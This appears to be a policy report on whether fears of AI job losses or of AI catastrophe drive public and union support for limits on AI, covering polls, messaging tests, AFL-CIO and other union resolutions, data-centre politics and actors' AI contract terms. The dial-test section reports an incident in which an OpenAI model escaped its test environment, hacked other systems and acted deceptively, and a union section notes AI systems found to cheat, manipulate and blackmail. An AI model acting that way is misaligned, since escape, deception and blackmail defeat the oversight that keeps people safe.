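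Several other teams have registered experiments. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic, and then to measure support for redistribution and for AI regulation separately. *AI Survey France* will give about 5,000 people information on their own occupation's exposure. Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, are using a Japanese survey panel and will ask its members the same questions again in early 2027 without giving them further information. That will be a better test of whether such effects last than Battiston and colleagues' smaller follow-up.

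### What the questionnaires left out

Participants can choose only from the policies that researchers included. The table sorts the measures in five of the experiments. The first column lists job protections and related measures, such as robot taxes, that make replacing workers more expensive without forbidding it. The middle column lists compensation.

| Experiment | Limits or taxes on automation | Compensation | Other measures |
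|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Tax on firms that use robots | Basic income, minimum wage, unemployment benefits, training, lower taxes on labour | Stronger rules for AI and social media, breaking up big technology companies, innovation subsidies |
| Golin and Rauh | Tax on income from robots | Basic income, unemployment benefits, early retirement, training, income support | Higher income tax |
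| Ladreit | None | Retraining, financial help | Regulation and taxes for firms in general, tariffs, immigration limits |
| Magistro and colleagues | Tax on firms that replace workers | Basic income, social spending, job guarantees, retraining | Trade barriers, immigration limits |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Limits on some uses of AI | Unemployment support, guaranteed jobs, training | None |

None of the five experiments offered respondents a limit on training frontier AI. The closest option was Battiston and colleagues' stronger regulation of AI and social media, but a respondent who chose it might have been thinking of deepfakes, children's phones or chatbots in schools. The omission is understandable, since economists and political scientists who study automation are interested in the welfare state. But without that option, experiments that find demand for compensation cannot show that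 people prefer it to a limit on training.

When pollsters do offer a limit on frontier AI, most respondents support it. In summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 per cent of 1,509 US adults in favour of pausing development of systems that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, with 16 per cent opposed. A year later, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that 72 per cent of 1,000 Americans supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. The questions differ, so the two figures do not show a trend. Both questions also make a pause sound sensible without mentioning its possible downsides. When Just Capital asked about those separately, 40 per cent said that losing American technological or military dominance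 would be a major problem.

Just Capital also asked supporters of a pause what they most wanted it to address. Data privacy came first at 21 per cent, followed by safety and loss of control at 20 per cent and the accuracy of AI's answers at 16 per cent. Only 10 per cent named job losses.

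## Do job fears or safety fears win more support for slowing AI?

Few of Just Capital's respondents gave job losses as their main reason for wanting a pause. But these respondents already supported a pause, and campaigners also need to know which worry gets people to act on AI in the first place. The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, tested this in October 2025. It wanted messages that would lead the public to demand rules on AI, and hoped those rules would also guard against catastrophe.

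### Jobs against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity). They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the messages that would do most and least to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. A message scored zero if people chose it as most and least motivating equally often.

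Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six.

This method stops people from calling everything important, but it only ranks the messages against each other, so the winning message could still move very few people. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, and most of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition never did. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One unpopular line, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. A better line about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found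 that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

Another of their findings weakens the case for the job route. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

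Trippenbach and colleagues hope for what they call spillover, in which anger about an everyday harm produces rules that also cover catastrophic ones. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Those deaths could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to a model that might escape control. It is harder to see how job losses would produce the same rules, since a safety audit doesn't help an accountant whom a model has replaced. The team also warns that campaigns could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

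The team suggests that extinction did so badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger that nobody has experienced. It has no direct evidence that these habits explain reactions to AI. It notes that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and argues that this was possible because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By the summer of 2026, campaigners also had a real event to point to.

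### Making catastrophe believable

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, to show researchers which lines persuade them. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

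The script that worked best began with problems people already recognised: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then turned to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it during testing, hacked others and acted deceptively. The script raised catastrophic risks only after that, and finished with six proposed rules.

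In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

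The story may not be the only cause of the improvement, because Engagious also dropped a weak claim that AI makes people dumber and had the new script admit that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood plot. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name a sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and researchers don't recruit them to represent the country, so the "sizable persuasive effect" it reports can't be converted into a share of voters. It also doesn't describe any group that heard about catastrophe without first hearing about jobs and children, so it is unclear whether that opening was needed.

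First-round participants supported the six rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres. The participants' support suggests that campaigners could win backing for safety rules without convincing everyone that AI might kill them. But none of the six would halt the training of a more capable model or restrict how an employer uses AI. They require very little of voters, who might feel differently about a rule with an obvious downside. Even so, some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, and conservatives in general accepted specific rules more readily than the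 idea of "more regulation".

### How many people worry, and in which party

The best numerical comparison is in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This is solid evidence of a tie, because the same people rated both aims on the same scale and the centre recruits its panel by random sampling rather than relying on volunteers.

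Polls that ask about job fears and safety fears separately give similar figures for each. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters published in April, 78 per cent agreed that AI would increase unemployment, 35 per cent strongly. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. In separate surveys of several thousand people, Blue Rose Research found that 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and that 69 per cent thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly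 harmful.

Extinction came last when Seismic asked people what would make them act, but roughly as many Americans worry about human survival as about jobs. Seismic's ranking may also be out of date. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that in September 2026, 11 months after Seismic's test, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that several colleagues publicly backed the warning. But Trippenbach and colleagues saw little evidence that a much-publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk had raised public interest in regulating AI, so the newer warnings may not have changed the ranking either.

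Many people who worry about AI safety are thinking of misuse by humans rather than a runaway superintelligence. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears terrorists using chatbots might be satisfied by strict controls on who can use a model, which would not restrict training.

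In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, a federal law that would cancel state rules on AI. The survey included extra respondents in six states, five of them Republican. Respondents read statements by well-known people without being told who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created.

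Hawley's language about workers clearly won more support than Andreessen's optimism. But we can't tell from the quotations whether job fears or safety fears win more support, because none of them mentions layoffs or a loss of control, and few people would object to moral discernment.

Job fears are spread more evenly between the parties, at least when pollsters ask only whether people are worried. In the Verasight survey, 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans expected AI to increase unemployment. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found a similar gap, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

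The pattern changes when pollsters ask about remedies. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Voters were further apart when Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives to out-innovate the rest of the world. Helping workers was the choice of 67 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 50 per cent of Donald Trump's. Part of the difference between the polls is probably due to wording, since the Blue Rose question set workers against American competitiveness, while the AI Policy Institute's statement mentioned no drawback. Still, Republicans who share the worry about jobs may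 oppose the remedies Democrats favour.

### From worry to limits on training

Several polls offered respondents something close to a frontier limit, and support varied greatly with the options offered. The AI Policy Institute, which published its findings under the banner of an "AI safety majority", surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February (*New Poll*, 2026). It tested principles from its own declaration on AI, which the Seismic Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies also endorsed. Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced.

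| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute | Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly accept that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
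| Common Dreams, reporting Data for Progress | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until experts can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or compulsory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

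Most voters will accept a ban when the alternative is no rules at all, but two-thirds prefer safety standards when those are an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The usual argument against slowing AI is that China would take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead as a result. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. "Stricter rules" could mean anything from a cap on training to labels on fake videos, so the result shows that the China argument has limits, but not which rules voters want.

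None of these polls shows whether people want a limit on frontier AI because they fear for jobs. CBS News (2026) comes closest. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict its use. This is only a correlation, and it concerns the use of AI, not its training.

Some poll questions also combine the two worries, so their results can't show which one wins more support. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 80 per cent chose a vision of AI in which it serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies answer for harm. Ten per cent chose fast development with few rules. People worried about their jobs and people worried about extinction would both pick the first. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 per cent of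 voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a plan for "AI regulation and job protection", which also combines the two issues.

A proper test would randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, a message about losing control of AI, or no message, then ask everyone whether they support a limit on frontier AI, a job protection and compensation. Seismic compared the messages but did not ask which laws people wanted. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute asked about laws but did not vary the reason given for them.

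The job messages that politicians have most reason to use promise economic protection rather than a slowdown in AI. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist ones about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its sample script, which does not propose slowing AI, predicts that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. It promises a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all funded by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

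## Where unions stand, and why data centres divide them

Unions are the organisations best placed to turn worry about jobs into bills, because they have lobbyists, campaign money and members in every state. The AFL-CIO alone has 65 unions and about 15 million workers, according to *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026). The federation holds a convention every four years, so the AI policy that delegates adopted in Minneapolis in June 2026 will probably guide it through the 2028 presidential election.

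### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The policy is part of Resolution 7, the AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, which also deals with trade, shipbuilding and electricity. Delegates passed it easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Its AI section contains eight principles, which the federation calls the Workers First AI Agenda and had already explained at more length in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They ask governments and companies to:

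1. Strengthen labour rights, so that employers negotiate with unions before they bring in new technology.
2. Restrict harmful uses of AI at work, such as hidden monitoring, and have a person review automated decisions about pay, discipline and firing.
3. Protect copyright, so that developers need consent and must pay before they train models on creative work.
4. Run retraining through unions and registered apprenticeships.
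5. Give workers a voice in AI research and development.
6. Make AI systems transparent, and make companies legally liable for the harm they do.
7. Buy AI for public agencies only if it meets high standards.
8. Protect civil rights and democracy, for example against biased algorithms and deepfakes.

The federation plans to campaign for job protections and compensation, with some consumer protection, under three headings. "Guardrails" means laws in every state on privacy, discrimination and safety, with limits on how governments use AI. "Guarantees" means trying to prevent job losses through bargaining and legislation, and strengthening the safety net for people who still lose work. "Growth" means giving workers a share of the gains from AI and the training to use it.

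In one sentence of the resolution, delegates go much further and say they want working people to decide "how and whether AI and other advanced technologies are developed and deployed". Taken literally, that would let workers veto the development of a new model. But the resolution gives them no way to exercise such a veto, and when delegates use similar wording again, they are asking employers to bargain over "the development and deployment of AI and technology in the workplace". Such bargaining would bind a company like OpenAI only if its own staff formed a union.

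The principle about research and development is just as narrow. The AFL-CIO explained in 2025 that workers should have a say in AI research funded by taxpayers, but private companies pay for most frontier training. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, told Brady that she wanted to "get workers in the lab" so that the people who do a job can shape the tools for it. The AFL-CIO has worked with Microsoft on those lines since December 2023. This approach aims to improve AI products and gives developers no reason to build fewer of them.

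The only demand that deals directly with training is about copyright, and it matters most to the unions of actors, musicians and writers. It could make training data more expensive, but a company that paid for its data could still train a model of any size. Legal liability might do more for safety, since the AFL-CIO wants penalties heavy enough to encourage companies to develop safe systems. The federation also wants protection for workers who report harms or misuse of AI, which could be written to cover engineers at the AI companies. Neither liability nor whistleblower protection would stop a training run, and Resolution 7 contains no limit on frontier AI and no call for a data-centre moratorium.

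Delegates welcomed data centres on the condition that union members build, run and guard them, and that operators pay a fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. They also said that keeping data centres in the United States was important for privacy and national security, an argument the industry uses too.

### What individual unions ask for

AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees, approved its own policy, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), in August. It commits the union to making AI a compulsory subject of bargaining for public employers and to opposing its use in decisions about people's rights. It also calls for taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining and support, modelled on the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

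AFSCME's delegates noted that AI systems have been found "to cheat, manipulate and blackmail", behaviour that safety researchers also cite when they argue for limits on frontier models. The delegates used it as a reason to keep AI away from benefit claims, but none of their eight commitments would restrict the companies that train such systems. Their opposition to preemption may help safety campaigners more than anything else in the document, because a federal law that cancelled state rules on workplace AI could also cancel state rules on frontier models.

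The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 2 million members, comes closer to a restriction on training, though for environmental reasons. A resolution in the AFT's *2026 Committee Reports* (2026), since posted on the union's website, contains a demand for enforceable limits on the carbon emissions, water consumption and energy use of AI and "large-scale computing operations". A strict enough energy cap would limit frontier training whatever the cap's purpose, but the union gives no figure, so it is impossible to tell whether its cap would do so. The resolution also contains proposals for a "tech tax" and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, and opposition to AI tools for elementary school pupils.

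The same resolution commits the union to promoting its National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying $23 million for it, according to The Real News Network. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reported that rank-and-file members have objected to union leaders embracing AI in this way. The money gives the AFT a reason to stay on good terms with three of the companies that a frontier limit would bind. But the union has still called for new taxes on them, and there is no direct evidence that the money changed its position on data centres.

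National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, has gone furthest by endorsing the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause data-centre construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that the union's president, Jamie Brown, explained the endorsement at Sanders's press conference in April by accusing hospital executives of using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing, replace nurses' judgment and watch them at work. So the nurses' complaint is about how AI is deployed, but the pause they support would also slow the building of sites for training it.

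The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), an AFT affiliate, also endorsed the bill, citing the safety of "local communities and humanity". This wording is unusually close to that of the safety campaigners, but the AAUP's main complaint is that universities sign expensive AI contracts without knowing what they will use the tools for.

The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, want safety operators in all driverless taxis and lorries, as the Massachusetts bill would require. Peter Finn, a vice president of the union, told Bomey (2026) in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, "We get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology". The word "develop" again overstates the policy, which covers only how the vehicles operate. The companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths to be kept on once the technology is safer.

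The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, has backed a 2025 Senate bill that would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person on request. Bills like this are popular among unions because they protect the jobs of one group of members without taking work from any other group.

State federations mostly repeat the national agenda, sometimes with additions. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) reproduces the eight principles nearly word for word. The council also proposes a retraining programme, perhaps funded by a tax on every contract or subscription that includes AI, and a right to bargain over whether an employer adopts AI at all.

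### What the building trades gain

Construction workers move from one project to the next, and their unions connect them to the jobs. Todd Vachon of Rutgers University told Bloomberg Law that if nobody is building, they live on unemployment benefits until those run out. Data centres have become the busiest part of the construction market while the rest of it shrinks. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that private spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres fell by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction.

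Data centres made up only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending in April, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Bloomberg Law. But the work is concentrated in a few places, and unions there depend on it heavily. Officials told Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, that data centres took up at least 40 per cent of union members' construction hours around Columbus, Ohio. They took up at least half of members' hours at Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the union's branch in the Washington area. KTTZ (2026) reported that a fourth-year apprentice there was working 60 hours a week at $43 an hour before overtime and hoped to save enough for a house. In southwestern Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' local that had taken on no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200, because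 data centres need power plants.

These unions belong to North America's Building Trades Unions, a group of 14 unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. Its membership hit a record in 2025. Sean McGarvey, its president, attributes this partly to data centres and partly to power plants and the factories that President Biden's laws subsidised.

In 2026 the building trades signed a series of agreements with AI companies and their investors. In March they formed a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers, and in April they announced a labour agreement for the campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Microsoft agreed to offer free AI courses to tradespeople (Axios, *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026), and Meta signed a national partnership in August (Washington Examiner, *Meta partners with trade unions to build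 AI data centers*, 2026). The agreements with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI fund apprenticeships and should put more union members on the sites.

Unions also give the companies political help. In a town where residents fear higher electricity bills, a local electrician is a much better advocate than an executive. Union members have filled the front rows at council meetings in Illinois and Indiana, sometimes as the only people speaking for the project. In September five of the building unions, including the IBEW and the plumbers, joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data-centre operator QTS to form the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the alliance would campaign in seven states, including Texas and Pennsylvania, for data-centre standards that would make moratoriums unnecessary.

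### Lobbying against moratoriums

Unions lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor later vetoed. They opposed a proposal in Illinois that would have required data centres to supply their own energy, and fought to keep a sales-tax exemption in Virginia. SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026) adds Colorado and Pennsylvania to the states where unions influenced or helped defeat restrictions. SMACNA, which represents contractors who employ sheet-metal workers, has an interest in making the unions look effective. But Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania on the other side of the debate, gave Levy a similar account. She said fellow Democrats were reluctant to support stricter rules when the unions had a weaker bill of their own.

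The IBEW has asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any bill that would ban data-centre construction, and its political department provides a toolkit to help them. According to the IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026), its position paper begins with the words "The IBEW is essential to the future of AI." Some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data-centre projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

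The lobbying has not stopped the backlash. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July. Governor Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium in New York in July, and Texas paused new grid connections soon afterwards. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that 45 of 46 ballot measures succeeded in November and that five states had suspended approvals by early December. The unions appear to have more influence over legislators than over voters.

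Their members are also less united than the leadership. Keith Brower Brown, who wrote the Labor Notes article, interviewed members of nine locals that build data centres. Many complained of dangerous crowding, 58-hour weeks and sites staffed by apprentices with hardly any experienced workers to train them. Others feared higher electricity bills, or that neighbours would come to resent the union. Two electricians spoke under false names because their union officers did not want public criticism of the projects. Labor Notes has long supported members who challenge their union's leaders, and nine locals are a small sample, so these interviews can't show how common such views are. They do suggest that not everyone who works on data centres supports them as union officials do.

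### The electricians' case and the office workers' case

Two union officials debated data centres in national newspapers. Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, wrote in the New York Times on 21 August that data centres were the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers. He argued that if unions automatically refused the work, it would go to states where unions are weaker. He added that streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots all depend on data centres.

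Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the Guardian in September. OPEIU represents office workers, whose tasks language models can often do. By Mills Rodrigo's summary, Turner argued that labour should unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. Leaders of the flight attendants' and nurses' unions have also called for limits on data centres. Labor Notes reports that all three unions are mainly worried about surveillance, automation and the use of AI against unions.

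Slaiman was writing about constructing data centres, and Turner about the AI that runs in them. An electrician earns wages from a data centre this year, whether it will store photographs or train a model that can do an accountant's job. The office worker's loss is uncertain, may come later and, as with missing hires, may never appear as a layoff. The electricians' union can therefore easily say exactly what wages its members would lose under a moratorium, while the office workers' union would struggle to say what jobs it would save.

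Slaiman's warning that the jobs would move is strongest against a ban in a single state. It is much weaker against the national pause that the nurses support, although companies could still build abroad. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, makes a broader argument. He told Levy that if the union declared its own moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right, since only about a third of commercial construction uses union labour, and a contractors' association thinks the share is similar for data centres. But even if plumbers kept doing the work, it would help opponents of data centres a good deal if the unions stopped lobbying against restrictions.

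### Why the federation avoids the question

The AFL-CIO cannot order a member union to do anything. Member unions pay it dues and can leave, as the Teamsters and several others did in 2005. The building trades unions have 3 million members, some of them Canadian, and could make up as much as a fifth of the federation. Backing a policy that took work away from them would start a fight that the federation's leaders might lose, while staying silent only disappoints the nurses and flight attendants.

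Resolution 7 fits this pattern closely. Its demands fall on employers, technology companies or governments, and none of the AI demands would take work away from another union's members, whereas a data-centre moratorium would. Where members disagreed about data centres, delegates seem to have chosen wording everyone could accept, such as leaving each state to decide what counts as a fair tax. Shuler called the conflict a "false choice" in April, arguing that policies could benefit both workers and communities. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios at the convention that "we can build data centers responsibly".

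About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium in April, but only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, also attended but later said the union had not called for a moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". By affecting the federation's policy, the building trades' objection may therefore also influence unions with no stake in construction. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants thought Resolution 7 fell short, and wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how AI affects each of them.

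The AFL-CIO has faced similar conflicts before. Its members in coal and construction disagreed with others about climate change, and the federation took some years to work through the dispute. Vachon expects AI to be harder because "the actual technology is the threat".

None of these public disputes was about training limits. There is no sign that anyone proposed a frontier limit at the convention, so its absence from Resolution 7 does not show that the unions rejected one. The building trades might accept safety rules that don't reduce construction work, such as testing models before release or reporting dangerous incidents. But a cap on the computing power used for training would reduce demand for the largest sites, so the building unions would have much the same reason to oppose it as they have to oppose a moratorium.

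### Unions outside the United States

Unions elsewhere also concentrate on how employers use AI. In 2024 the British union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published a model bill that would require employers to consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and would let workers ask for a human review. The TUC said in a recent newsletter that its representative on the Mayor of London's taskforce on AI and jobs would press for a "pro-worker AI strategy". Since December 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation has called for an EU directive on algorithms at work that would keep humans in control of decisions about staff.

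The Hyundai Motor union in South Korea has taken a harder line. In January 2026, after the company announced plans to put humanoid robots in its factories, the union declared that no robot would enter the workplace without its agreement. Such a veto could slow the spread of robots considerably, but it applies only inside the factory.

The British example most directly relevant to frontier training is at Google DeepMind, where staff at the London office have voted to unionise. The TUC reported that they had asked management to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The vote came as Google was completing a contract with the Pentagon, and the workers said they were concerned about how others would use their work. They did not ask for less powerful models. But they help to build frontier AI, and if they win recognition they will be able to bargain with the company that trains it,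 which nurses and office workers cannot do.

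## What actors, writers and other creative workers have won

American film and television writers and actors were the first large group of workers to strike over generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) walked out in May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors and other performers, followed in July. Pay was at least as important as AI in both disputes. Both unions had settled by November.

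The writers won promises that studios would tell them when material they were given came from AI and would not make them use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The actors won rights over digital copies of themselves. Neither union got a ban on training AI with its members' work. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told members that it could revisit training if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that it requires consent.

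### Digital replicas

A digital replica is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness, made with AI or other digital tools. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* sets out the conditions that studios accepted in 2023, which remain the basis of the film and television contract. A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and pay for the time. The actor must consent by separately signing or initialing a conspicuous passage, and the producer must describe the intended use in reasonable detail. Consent covers only named projects, so a studio can't acquire the right to use an actor's face in unspecified future projects.

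If a studio uses an actor's digital replica in the film it was made for, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have worked and pays for those days at the actor's usual daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. Using the replica can still save the studio money on sets, travel and scheduling. Exceptions include cases where the actor's existing fee would already have covered the extra work. Editors may also clean up a performance without asking the actor.

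Extras have one protection that directly preserves jobs. Studios can't use replicas to fill the places that the contract reserves for human background actors.

The right to consent protects performers less than it might seem to, because a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) confirms. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an extra who needs the day's wages has much less choice.

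The current contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42 per cent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted, and a strike had never looked likely, Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported. The main changes on replicas, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes, close gaps that technology or drafting had left:

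- Studios can now build a replica from a film's own footage, without a scan. The actor has the same rights over it as over a scanned one.
- From July 2027 a studio needs consent before it uses a replica to dub a new film into another language. Previously it did not.
- A studio that uses a replica made outside the production must pay at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals, the payments actors receive when a film or programme is shown again. Until 2026 the fee was open to negotiation.
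- A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.
- Producers must have a business reason for a scan, though they needn't volunteer it.
- During a strike, studios may not use a replica to do work that the performer could refuse to do.

The strike clause may be the most important of these for the union's future, because without it a studio could have kept filming with digital copies of the striking performers.

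### Casting an AI-generated performer

The contract treats "synthetics" separately. A synthetic is a figure that generative AI creates to pass for a human performer, in a role the producer hasn't hired anyone to play. It doesn't resemble any identifiable performer, and no human voices it. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" whose publicity alarmed many actors.

A studio must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain before it uses an AI-generated performer, even for one scene of a series. Studios have also agreed that they don't intend to give such a performer a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The studio must show that value in comparison with both a live actor and a replica of a real one. For example, a studio probably couldn't justify an AI-generated shopkeeper by arguing that the character has to fall through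 a burning roof, because a replica could do that and the actor it is based on would be paid.

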